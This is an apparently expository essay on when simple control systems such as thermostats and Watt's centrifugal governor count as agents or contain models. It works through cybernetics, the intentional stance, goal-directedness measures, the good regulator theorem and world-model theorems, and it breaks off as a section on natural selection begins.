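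According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics. Its account of purpose also explained how purposeful behaviour breaks down. A machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots, corrects too far, and swings more and more widely. People with a damaged cerebellum do the same when they lift a glass of water, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that controlling this kind of feedback is the cerebellum's main function.

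"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions thermostats. A thermostat has negative feedback, but the paper's classification allows purpose only in *active* behaviour, where the object itself supplies the output energy. A soaring bird counts as passive because it steers with energy that stays outside it. A wall thermostat supplies none of the heat, so by this definition it is passive and has no purpose on its own. The thermostat, heater and fuel together do have a purpose. As with Samengo's gas and demon, the result depends on where the observer draws the boundary.

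### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) attributed three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and said he did so "partly as a provocation". Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the philosopher John Searle's story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, to which McCarthy gave the same three beliefs. Searle called this his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for the digital computer.

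McCarthy set rules for ascribing beliefs, however. The beliefs should be consistent, change sensibly with what the machine observes, and lead to actions that serve its goals. There should also be no more of them than are needed to explain the behaviour. Under this last rule stones have no beliefs, since a stone that never changes can be explained equally well without any. Dennett makes a similar argument about a lectern that is said to stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. This belief and desire add no predictions, since everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put.

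McCarthy found it useful to ascribe beliefs to thermostats when diagnosing a fault in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Speaking of beliefs helped him separate faults in sensing from faults in acting. For the same reason, he would say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows that the room is too cold, because this directs the repairer to the wires instead of the thermostat.

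It is less clear that there is one correct list of beliefs. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to breaking a code. Codebreakers can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find a second one unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message because its behavior is simple enough to fit more than one set of beliefs. McCarthy offers a second reading, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and cannot say which reading is better. Dennett is willing to ascribe about half a dozen beliefs, including one about whether the boiler is on, which McCarthy does not ascribe.

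Dennett then takes most of this back. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It can believe only that some unspecified thing is too much one way or the other. To give those states richer content, he would add more connections to the world, such as an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering in the room.

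Biehl and Virgo's belief interpretation gives a more exact way to check such an interpretation, though they do not apply it to thermostats. The internal state of a thermostat without the gap is just its last reading, cold or warm. If the hidden cause is whether the room is cold or warm, and the sensor is never wrong, Bayes' rule prescribes certainty that the room is cold after a cold reading, whatever the previous belief. The thermostat enters the matching state, and starting the heater is then the best action for the goal of a comfortable room. The interpretation is consistent, and it is not the trivial one available for any machine, because it concerns the room instead of a copy of the machine's own state.

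A consistent interpretation of the thermostat depends on assuming that it trusts its sensor completely. Suppose instead that one reading in ten is wrong, and that the room changes between cold and warm about once in a hundred readings. After a long run of cold readings and a single warm one, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.9 that the room is still cold. The thermostat has no state for "probably still cold", so it switches to its warm state and turns off the heater. It therefore has no consistent interpretation under this assumption. A controller would need more internal state to have one.

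The unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* counts against all of these ascriptions, since one mechanical explanation covers everything a single thermostat does. But McCarthy points out that the ascribed beliefs stay the same across all possible thermostats, while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. A metal strip and an electronic sensor, for example, have little in common physically. Dennett makes a similar point about Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They miss something real if they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

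So a purely physical description of one thermostat leaves out a pattern, but we can describe that pattern without attributing beliefs to the thermostat. "Turns on the heat below the set temperature" describes what thermostats are designed to do, and it applies to every working thermostat, whatever its internal mechanism.

### Disturbing the room

William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, proposed an experiment for finding out what a system controls. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the experimenter guesses the quantity, disturbs it in various ways and observes what the system does. If the system cancels the disturbances, it controls that quantity. If the quantity changes as much as it would have without the system, the experimenter should try another guess.

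Suppose a heater that runs all the time keeps a room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. To hold the room at 20 degrees, the heater has to run a third of the time when it is 10 degrees outside, two thirds of the time at 0 degrees, and all the time at −10. Averaged over each hour, the room temperature hardly changes, while the heater's output closely follows the outdoor temperature, although the thermostat has no sensor outdoors. Perceptual control theory predicts this pattern for any good controller. According to The Psychologist, there should be no reliable statistical relationship between a system's controlled input and its output. Powers published experiments on this in 1978, in which people controlled a cursor with a joystick.

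The experiment can also show that the goal was described carelessly. An open window makes the heater run more and a loud radio does not, so the thermostat controls temperature and not noise. More precisely, it keeps its own metal strip near 20 degrees, and the room stays at 20 only as long as the strip and the room are equally warm. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat, the heater stays off and the room goes cold.

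The thermostat also passes Flint's convergence test if the room and the heater count as part of the system. On a winter day, the room ends up within the gap from any starting temperature in the heater's range, and it returns there after somebody airs it. A small turn of the dial changes the target, so the system is far easier to retarget than a river. A ball in a valley passes the convergence test too, but it responds differently to a steady disturbance. If someone pushes the ball with constant force, it comes to rest partway up the slope and stays there until they let go. A room with a window left open all evening still returns to about 20 degrees if the heater is strong enough, because the heater runs as long as an error remains.

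### Twenty readings

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge", because the rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They do not work through the calculation for a thermostat, but the formulas from their balloon experiment can be applied to it.

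Suppose an observer records 20 readings, 10 at 19 degrees and 10 at 21. If we ignore the gap, the thermostat turns the heater on at every cold reading and off at every warm one.

In the balloon experiment, a device has a separate noise level for each context. The observer does not know how often a device departs from its usual action, and averages over all possible rates. For 10 cold readings with the same action each time, this gives

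$$\int_0^1(1-\epsilon)^{10}\,d\epsilon=\frac1{11}.$$

The 10 warm readings give another 1/11, so the device mixture assigns the record a probability of 1/121.

For the agent mixture, suppose that the candidate goals are to keep the room at 15, 20 or 25 degrees. An agent has just one noise level for the whole record, so the goal of 20 degrees gives it a probability of 1/21. The goal of 15 would call for the heater to be off every time, and the goal of 25 for it to be on every time. Both fit only half the record and contribute almost nothing. With three equally weighted goals, the agent mixture comes to about 1/63, and

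$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{1/63}{1/121+1/63}=\frac{121}{121+63}\approx0.66.$$

With $N$ candidate goals of which one fits, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is $121/(121+21N)$. If the observer also considers targets of 5, 10 and 30 degrees, $N$ is 6 and the probability falls to 0.49. Adding these three candidate goals is enough to change the thermostat's classification from probable agent to probable device.

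A longer record does not usefully settle the matter, because the probability of "agent" rises even though the thermostat keeps doing the same thing. With six goals, it rises to 0.81 after 100 readings and 0.98 after 1,000, because the device mixture has two noise levels to learn and the agent mixture has one. A finer thermometer has an even larger effect. If all 20 readings differ by a fraction of a degree, and each counts as a new context, a device of this kind learns nothing from one reading about the next. The device mixture then assigns the record a probability of $2^{-20}$, and with three goals the odds in favour of "agent" are more than 16,000 to 1. The odds are this high only because the list of devices omits the rule an engineer would try first, which is to switch on below a certain temperature.

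The observer could instead treat the two hypotheses alike. With two possible readings and two possible actions, there are four rules: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. Each rule has equal weight and a single noise level. "On when cold" and "on when warm" both give the record a probability of 1/21, the latter because averaging over all noise levels includes a device that always does the opposite of its rule. The two rules that ignore the temperature contribute almost nothing, so the device mixture comes to 1/42. With three goals in the agent mixture, the probability of "agent" is now 0.40.

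The three goals still include no match for the rule "on when warm". If the observer adds a fourth goal, keeping the room *away* from 20 degrees, each goal calls for exactly the behavior that one of the four rules produces. The two mixtures then assign the same probability to every possible record, and the result is exactly one half, whatever the thermostat does and however long the observer watches.

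This last calculation is the fairest. It supports both Dennett's choice of example and the objection by Kenton and colleagues that a goal cannot shorten the description of a system with so few possible behaviours. The other results come from the list of goals, the list of devices and the way each hypothesis handles noise.

### Replacing the heater with a cooler

The thermostat gets the maximum goal-directedness score, 0.69 per decision, for a target of 20 degrees. This assumes that cold and warm readings are equally common, and that the utility is $+1$ if the thermostat's action moves the room towards 20 degrees and $-1$ if the action moves it away. The case then has the same form as the mouse that always finds the cheese, which gets the same score. For a target of 25 degrees, the thermostat scores 0, because the best policy on these readings is to heat all the time and the thermostat heats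 half the time, as a blind guesser would.

Now someone removes the heater and connects a cooling unit to the same circuit. The strip still closes the contact when the room is cold, which now makes it colder. The unchanged thermostat does the wrong thing at every reading, and it still scores 0.69 for the original goal, like the mouse that always runs away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this feature of MEG on the ground that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility function, good or bad, is an accident. To mark such cases as negative, one would multiply the score by the sign of

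$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U],$$

the difference between the utility that the system achieves and what random choices would achieve. The thermostat would then score $-0.69$.

The score agrees with the 1943 account when it includes the sign. The cooler has turned negative feedback into positive feedback, so once the room is cold it gets colder until the cooler reaches its limit. But neither version of the score would distinguish a thermostat that keeps its old rule from one that could have learned a new one, if both have behaved the same way so far.

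A system passes the adaptation test if it changes its behavior when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues explain the test using a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooler. A mouse that has time to learn goes left when the cheese moves to the left, but the thermostat keeps closing the contact in a cold room however long the cooler has been there, so by this test it is not an agent. McCarthy proposed calling an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. By that definition, the thermostat acts deliberately if the dial setting counts as its intention, because it responds to changes in the setting.

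A slightly better thermostat would respond to both. After the trouble with the valve, McCarthy imagined a heating system that would detect whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them. Suppose a thermostat compares how the room temperature changes with the circuit open and closed, and reverses its rule if closing the circuit cools the room. After a few hours, it will control the new unit correctly. It also meets both conditions for a terminal edge. Nothing lies downstream of the temperature in this model, and if the thermostat's output had no effect on the room, it would measure no difference between open and closed and would not reverse its rule.

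Whether the thermostat's *policy* has changed depends on the description. One can say that the thermostat had one rule and then learned another, or that it always had a single, longer rule that takes into account everything that has happened since it was installed. On the second description, nothing has adapted and the thermostat fails the test. The choice between the two depends on whether a single run lasts a few minutes or a whole winter. A reader commenting on the summary Kenton and colleagues posted of their paper argued more generally that there is no clear boundary between the events in a run and the mechanisms behind them, because people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event.

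### Whether the designers count

An ordinary thermostat fails the test by itself, but its designers would probably have built it to switch the unit on when the room is warm if they had known that the unit would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that the thermostat *together with its creation process* is an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by receiving rewards for good results. A finished policy generally fails by itself, but the policy and its training together pass, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

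They admit that having to look at the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Taken alone, the thermostat is no more an agent than the rock that happens to block a pipe, since neither would change if its surroundings did. But somebody chose which way the thermostat's strip should bend, whereas nobody would have made the rock larger for a wider pipe. Knowing how a device was created also helps predict what it will do. For example, someone who knows that a manufacturer tests its thermostats in heated rooms can tell which way the contact closes without opening the case.

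The reader who commented on the summary objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that treating an object and the process that made it as one thing spread out over time is odd enough to need its own defence. The reader added that a finished policy is either an abstract description of behaviour or a stored copy of that description, and that people don't ordinarily mean either when they talk about an agent.

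A more serious problem is that almost anything passes the adaptation test when its creation process is included. Filan's bottle cap then also counts as an agent, because manufacturers would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks. The creation process includes human designers, who pass the test on their own, so the result reveals very little about the thermostat or the bottle cap.

The "thermostat with its creation process" may have a goal other than room temperature. Its designers might care about warm rooms only because customers pay for them. In that case, if the causal model includes sales as a variable that depends on room temperature, and an experimenter cuts the temperature off from sales, the designers stop adjusting the thermostat to the heater. The edge from the temperature then fails the first condition for a terminal edge, and the test labels sales as the utility instead.

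If a builder installs the cooler ten years after the thermostat left the factory, the designers may never hear of it, and the room will be cold until someone who lives there notices. The designers could adapt the thermostat's rule, but they did so before the sale. A frozen policy likewise stays fixed until someone trains it again. The verdict on the system alone is the one to use for predicting what such a system will do in circumstances its makers did not foresee. The creation process is better treated as evidence about the system's likely fixed rule than as part of the agent.

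*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the chosen *reference frame*. It uses a definition from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The verdict varies because one can draw the thermostat's boundary in several places and interpret its goal in several ways. The paper predicts that refining the definition will not remove this dependence.

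The cases above support this, since whether the 1943 account found a purpose depended on the boundary, and whether the goal was warmth or sales depended on the choice of variables. But once somebody has fixed the frame, the cooler experiment has a definite result that they cannot choose. Dennett similarly holds that people choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not how well it then predicts behavior.

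### Definitions that ask for more

Several recent definitions exclude the thermostat by requiring something it lacks. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the adaptation test into three conditions for *functional agency*, each a matter of degree. The system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The thermostat meets the first condition in the simplest, purely reactive way, and does not meet the other two. Miehling and colleagues describe its model of the room as "implicit in design" and do not count it. In effect, they decide the question of the creation process against the thermostat. A robotic gripper that corrects its grip when a finger becomes less responsive meets the conditions much better, as do language models, which can at least adapt within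 a conversation.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agent" for systems that deliberate using a model of the world, and counts the thermostat as one only under the looser definitions common in artificial intelligence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent, because circumstances may prevent the system from doing what it otherwise could. For example, a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out its intentions. One therefore has to examine a system's internal workings, and a thermostat has nothing inside it that could evaluate alternatives.

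*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) would exclude the thermostat for yet another reason. It requires an agent to have five elements, each at least partly present: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and an appraisal of what matters in the current situation. A thermostat has feedback, but nothing in it weighs what matters. Ferreira argues that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target that is already active, but not how one target comes to matter more than another, or whether the right response is to act, wait or ask. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. Its emphasis on appraisal also reflects its subject, personal assistants that have to decide when to interrupt someone, whereas a thermostat has only one target and nobody to interrupt.

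All four exclude the thermostat, but this is not much evidence in their favour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* says that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, and uses this as a reason to reject definitions based on behaviour. If that intuition was used to choose a definition, the thermostat's exclusion cannot also count as a success for the definition.

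Improved thermostats are more informative, because the definitions disagree about them. A thermostat that learns whether its output raises or lowers the temperature satisfies Miehling and colleagues to a small degree, since it represents one fact about outcomes and changes its behaviour when that fact changes. It has nothing that Ferreira would call appraisal, and it hardly deliberates. Another thermostat might contain a fixed model of how the house gains and loses heat, read the weather forecast, compare several times for starting the heater, and choose the cheapest one that will have the house warm by seven. This is a modest form of deliberation with a model. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep using the same model to compare starting times, even though the model is now wrong.

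## Engine governors and the claim that a controller contains a model

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a roughly steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle, and two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens. Unlike a room thermostat, which switches the heating on and off, the governor works continuously, with the arms, valve and engine all affecting one another.

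The governor does not hold the speed constant, however. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations, in which the engine comes to rest at a steady speed where

$$\cos\psi_0=\frac{G}{k},\qquad n^2\omega_0^2=\frac{g}{l\cos\psi_0}.$$

Here $\psi_0$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $\omega_0$ the speed of the engine, $G$ the load, $n$ the gear ratio between engine and spindle, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ the gravitational acceleration, and $k$ a constant relating the height of the balls to the engine's torque. The equations together make the steady speed proportional to $1/\sqrt G$. If the load rises by 21%, an engine that ran at 100 revolutions a minute settles at about 91. The engine needs more steam to drive the heavier load, and only lower arms let in more steam. The arms stay lower only while the spindle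 turns more slowly. This is still much better than having no governor, because in the same equations an engine with a fixed valve keeps speeding up or slowing down as long as the steam and the load do not match exactly.

The governor gets the same results as the thermostat on two of the tests, although nobody who proposed the tests applied them to the governor. With a steady load and enough friction to stop the arms from swinging, the engine and governor together pass the convergence test, because the speed returns to the same value from a wide range of starting speeds, and a different gear sets a new target speed. The governor by itself fails the adaptation test. If somebody reverses the linkage so that rising arms open the valve, the arms still rise as the engine speeds up, and the engine accelerates out of control.

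The governor is better known from a dispute about whether anything in it *represents* the engine's speed. The dispute matters for agency because, on many accounts, including the belief interpretation, agents have a model of their surroundings. If control requires a model, then even a governor has one.

### Control without representation

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example to argue against the view that thinking is computation. A computer with the governor's job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. At each stage, symbols inside the computer would stand for things outside it. The governor does the job without symbols or stages. Van Gelder suggested that brains may work this way too, and that the mathematics of dynamical systems may describe them better than a program does.

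He granted that arm angle and engine speed are closely related, but held that "mere correlation does not make something a representation". He also argued that even the correlation breaks down when the governor is most needed. When the load rises and the engine slows, the arms take time to fall and let in more steam, and during that time their angle does not match the speed. By his criterion, a system contains representations if describing it in those terms helps to explain it.

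Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, apply the same criterion and reach the opposite conclusion. They treat the time the arms take to fall as the time the governor takes to finish its calculation. In their view, the height of the sliding collar represents the speed. This explains why the engineer designed the linkage as he did, and it puts governors, digital thermostats and a driver turning a car's heater knob in one class. By their account, all control systems compute. They are right that the delay is a weak argument against representation, since a thermometer also lags behind the temperature of a bath but still represents it.

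Their account requires a user for whom the calculation is done. They identify the engine as this user, then call it a proxy for the engineer who designed it. They also compare a control system as a whole to an axe or a bridge, and accept that one can explain what it does from the outside without mentioning anything abstract. This leaves less disagreement than their conclusion suggests. A designer has good reason to think of the collar as showing the speed, but once the governor is bolted to the engine, the forces on its parts account for everything it does. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) attributes most of the discomfort with the representational view to the fact that the parts interact entirely through forces.

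### The governor as a predictor

Baltieri and colleagues describe the governor as if it made predictions. They use *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent reduces the difference between what it expects to sense and what it does sense, either by changing its expectations or by acting on the world. In their description, the governor senses its own arm angle $\psi$ and expects the angle to drift back towards the steady value $\psi_0$. They assume that this expected drift is extremely fast, so the governor in effect always expects $\psi_0$. It reduces its prediction error by changing its action $a$, the opening of the valve, at the rate

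$$\frac{da}{dt}=-c\,(\psi-\psi_0).$$

Baltieri and colleagues then choose the remaining constants so that $c=\sin(\psi_0)\,k/I$, where $I$ is the flywheel's moment of inertia. This makes the right-hand side the same as in the ordinary equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady value.

The match proves that one can describe a governor as a predictor, but as Baltieri and colleagues say, it is not evidence that the governor predicts anything. They chose the noise terms and the fast drift, and neither corresponds to a part of the governor, so they call looking for the model inside it a category mistake. The description also works in reverse, with the engine as an agent controlling what it senses of the governor. They worry that such a description can fit virtually any system, and other researchers have likened evolution to a form of Bayesian inference.

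They do not discuss a problem that also follows from the equations. The steady angle $\psi_0$ depends on the load, so when the load changes, the angle that the governor supposedly expects changes before any part of the governor has moved, which means that no part of the governor can be storing that expectation.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between *being* a model and *having* one. To an outside observer, a governor can be a model of its surroundings, but a system that has a model uses it to make predictions. The paper suggests that having a model may matter for imagination and for thinking about what might have happened. It argues that the hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if the hypothesis leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. The active inference description of the governor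 does not meet this standard, since it reproduces an equation that engineers already had.

### The good regulator theorem

According to a well-known slogan from cybernetics, no good controller can do without a model. It comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*. In their setting, an event $s$ occurs in the system, the regulator responds with $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, $s$ covers the movements of the bird and the gun, $r$ is what happens in the hunter's brain, and $z$ is whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcome is as predictable as possible, meaning that its entropy

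$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

is as low as it can be. They prove that the *simplest* of the most successful regulators always respond to the same $s$ with the same $r$. A mapping $h$ from system events to responses therefore describes everything such a regulator does.

To illustrate the proof, suppose that half of all days are cold and the rest are mild. On mild days the regulator leaves the heater off, and the room is comfortable. On cold days it turns the heater on four times out of five, and the room is comfortable if the heater is on and chilly if it is off. The room is therefore comfortable 90% of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to 0. In general, whenever the same $s$ leads to different outcomes, shifting probability from one response to another can lower the entropy. Under the best regulators, each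 $s$ therefore leads to only one outcome. These regulators may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, such as burning coal or gas, but a simpler regulator that always burns coal does equally well.

The title claims much more than this. A regulator that tosses a coin between coal and gas is as successful as any other, and Conant and Ashby admit that it need not be a model, though they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". A more serious problem is that "model" means very little here. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees when its door is shut and follows the weather when the door is open. The best regulator shuts the door in all weathers. The mapping $h$ then sends every kind of weather to the same response, so the regulator counts as a model of the weather even though it carries no information about the weather. "Good" is also an odd word for low entropy, since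 a heater that always brings a room to exactly 50 degrees achieves an entropy of 0.

The theorem is even less informative about a governor. Conant and Ashby distinguish between regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance and regulators that respond to the error it produces. For example, when icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its blood warms without cooling first. A governor responds to the error, because it reacts only after the engine's speed has changed. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation primitive and inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, and they concentrate on the other kind. They say the theorem covers both, but for a governor it would show at most that the position of the arms depends on the state of the engine, which van Gelder never denied.

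*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) repairs the argument by adding a condition that makes a model necessary. The regulator makes observations, stores some information from them, and only then receives its task. If the only possible task is to decide whether to take an umbrella, the regulator only needs to store whether rain is more likely than not. But if the task may be to accept or refuse a bet on rain at any odds, it has to store the probability of rain, because for any two probabilities there is a bet worth taking at one and not at the other. If the range of tasks is wide enough, the best regulator that stores no more than it needs will store the probability of each state of the system, given its observations. A governor has only one task, so this argument gives no reason to think that it stores these probabilities.

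### What an integral controller stores

Control engineers have a separate result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a controller returns a system exactly to its target despite a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the system's constants change slightly, then the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

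For example, let the temperature $x$ of a room change at the hourly rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-0.5x+u+d,$$

where $u$ is the heating that the controller supplies and $d$ is the effect of everything else, such as sunshine. The target is 20 degrees. To hold the room there, the controller has to supply $u=10-d$, which is 6 when $d=4$ and 3 when $d=7$.

A *proportional* controller sets the heating according to the present error, for instance $u=6+(20-x)$. When $d=4$, the room settles at 20. When the sun comes out and $d$ rises to 7, the room settles at 22, because it takes an error of 2 degrees to keep the heating down at 4. An *integral* controller keeps changing the heating until the error is gone:

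$$\frac{du}{dt}=0.1\,(20-x).$$

The heating stops changing only when $x=20$, so the controller settles at $u=6$ when $d=4$ and at $u=3$ when $d=7$. It never measures $d$, but anyone who knows the equation can calculate $d$ from the stored value of $u$.

This controller's "model" copies only the behavior of a constant disturbance, which obeys $dd/dt=0$, just as the stored value obeys $du/dt=0$ when there is no error. The model does not include the rate at which the room loses heat, 0.5, and it is wrong for other kinds of disturbance. If $d$ rises by 0.3 every hour, the heating has to fall by 0.3 every hour, which requires a lasting error of 3 degrees, so the room stays at 23. To bring it back to 20, the controller would need to store a second number for how fast the disturbance is growing.

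The governor behaves like the proportional controller. Its arms stay in a new position only while the speed differs from its earlier value, as with the engine that slows from 100 revolutions a minute to 91, so the internal model principle does not imply that it contains a model. Its arm angle tracks the load, since $\cos\psi_0=G/k$, but the proportional controller's heating, at 6 and then at 4, also tracks the sunshine. The integral controller differs from both because it stores a value that stays at its new level after the error has gone. An on-off thermostat has no such value, because its one stored bit records only which limit the room last reached.

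### A belief for every regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the slogan that covers every regulator, but with a different meaning of "model". An observer first chooses a *good set*, the combined states of a system and its surroundings that count as success. The system is a good regulator if there is at least one set $R$ of good states that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. The observer can then assign to each internal state of the system the belief that the surroundings are in one of the states that $R$ pairs with that internal state. The paper proves that these beliefs always change consistently with the system's actions and what it senses, though the system may forget some of what it could have inferred. According to these beliefs, the system is always meeting its goal.

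A toy governor, which is not one of their examples, illustrates this. Its arms are either low or high. At each step, low arms raise the engine's speed by 1 and high arms reduce it by 1. The arms then go low if the speed is 100 or less, and high if it is 101 or more. Suppose success means any speed from 95 to 106. The observer can choose an $R$ that pairs low arms with speeds from 95 to 100 and high arms with speeds from 101 to 106. Low arms then stand for the belief that the speed is between 95 and 100. If the arms are low for two steps in a row, a perfect reasoner could rule out 95, but the governor has no memory of the previous step, so its low arms still stand for the full range.

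The observer could also pair low arms with a speed of exactly 100 and high arms with exactly 101, since the engine alternates between these two speeds once it reaches them. Low arms now stand for certainty that the speed is 100. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing about the machine makes one more correct than the other. The observer's choice is still limited, because no suitable $R$ exists if success means a speed of exactly 100, or any speed above 110.

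The theorem covers every regulator because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, but it keeps doors open, so it counts as a good regulator with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues see no need to take that interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects one by one and whose changing beliefs reflect real knowledge of the case. They place many systems between these extremes but give no measure of how trivial a model is. The toy governor has two beliefs that change with the engine's speed, so its model is only slightly less trivial than the doorstop's.

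### Treating a system as if it were an agent

This theorem belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies when an observer can consistently treat a system as an agent and leaves open whether it really is one. As Biehl and Virgo note, a consistent interpretation depends only on the machine. A governor on a shelf therefore has the same interpretations as one on an engine. How the governor was made also makes no difference, whereas in the adaptation test, including the creation process can change the result.

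In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only how a system would behave after any history of inputs, not its internal states. They look for an imagined environment, with an event that counts as success, in which the system's behaviour is at least as likely as any other to succeed at least once. This environment and its success event together represent the system's beliefs and goal. The system may be unable to tell whether it has succeeded, but its actions matter only if it has not, so the observer can update the system's beliefs as if it has not.

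Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. For example, a system that acts at random is optimal in an environment where it succeeds whatever it does. A stricter test requires the system's behaviour to be the only optimal behaviour in the imagined environment, so that the beliefs and the goal are enough to predict what the system will do. All deterministic systems can meet this requirement, and no others can. If an optimal system chooses at random between two actions, both must be equally good, so a system that always took one of them would also be optimal.

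Limits on memory can change this. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver without memory cannot do better than that, and can do that well only by choosing at random.

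The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), says that its work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart by methods that start with a well-defined class of each. The agent-or-device test is such a method. The paper is right that the existence of an interpretation cannot separate the two classes, since every system has one. But the agent-or-device test also relies on its weights, and the adaptation test relies on experiments. The theorem does not show that the differences these tests find are unreal, but it does mean that anyone who relies on those differences has to defend the chosen weights or experiment.

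### When a system must have a world model

Some theorems do prove that a system must have a model, but only if the system can do far more than regulate. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider a decision-maker that is told how its environment has changed and chooses a policy for the changed environment. They prove that if its policies remain close to optimal over a large range of changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. If the policies are optimal, the model is exact. The theorem assumes that different environments call for different decisions, and that a decision affects the payoff without changing anything else the payoff depends on. A bet on the weather, for example, does not change the weather.

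In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The agent has to accept a wide range of goals, including long sequences of steps, and achieve each with a probability not too far below the best possible. The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that its rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other.

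The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose pulling a lever restarts a stalled engine 30% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals for 100 pulls: at most $k$ restarts, or more than $k$. A competent agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is well below 30 and "at most $k$" when it is well above. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. Similar choices for other states and actions yield the rest of the model, and longer goals make it more accurate. An agent that is competent only at immediate goals need not have such a model.

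Virgo and colleagues suggest that their own theorem could lay the groundwork for extracting world models in this way. But the observer has much less freedom here than with the toy governor, whose low arms could stand for either certainty or a vague belief. Two experimenters who offer the same agent the same choices will get the same estimate of how often the lever works.

A governor does not meet the conditions of either theorem. An engineer can change its target speed with a different gear, but the target is always a steady speed, never a goal such as running the engine fast for an hour and then stopping it. The governor receives no description of changes in its environment, and if somebody reverses the linkage, it drives the engine away from the target. Its valve also affects the result by changing the engine's speed, which the 2024 theorem does not allow. The extraction procedure cannot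 begin, because nobody can offer a governor a choice between two goals.

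## Natural selection

Natural selection occurs in any population whose members differ, pass their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. It has produced eyes and wings, and biologists often speak of it as favouring a trait or solving a problem. Unlike a thermostat, though, it has no sensor, dial or valve, and nobody designed it.

The simplest model ignores mutation, sex and chance, and divides a population into types that breed true. The *fitness* $f_i$ of a type is the average number of offspring that each of its members leaves. If the type makes up a share $x_i$ of one generation, its share of the next is

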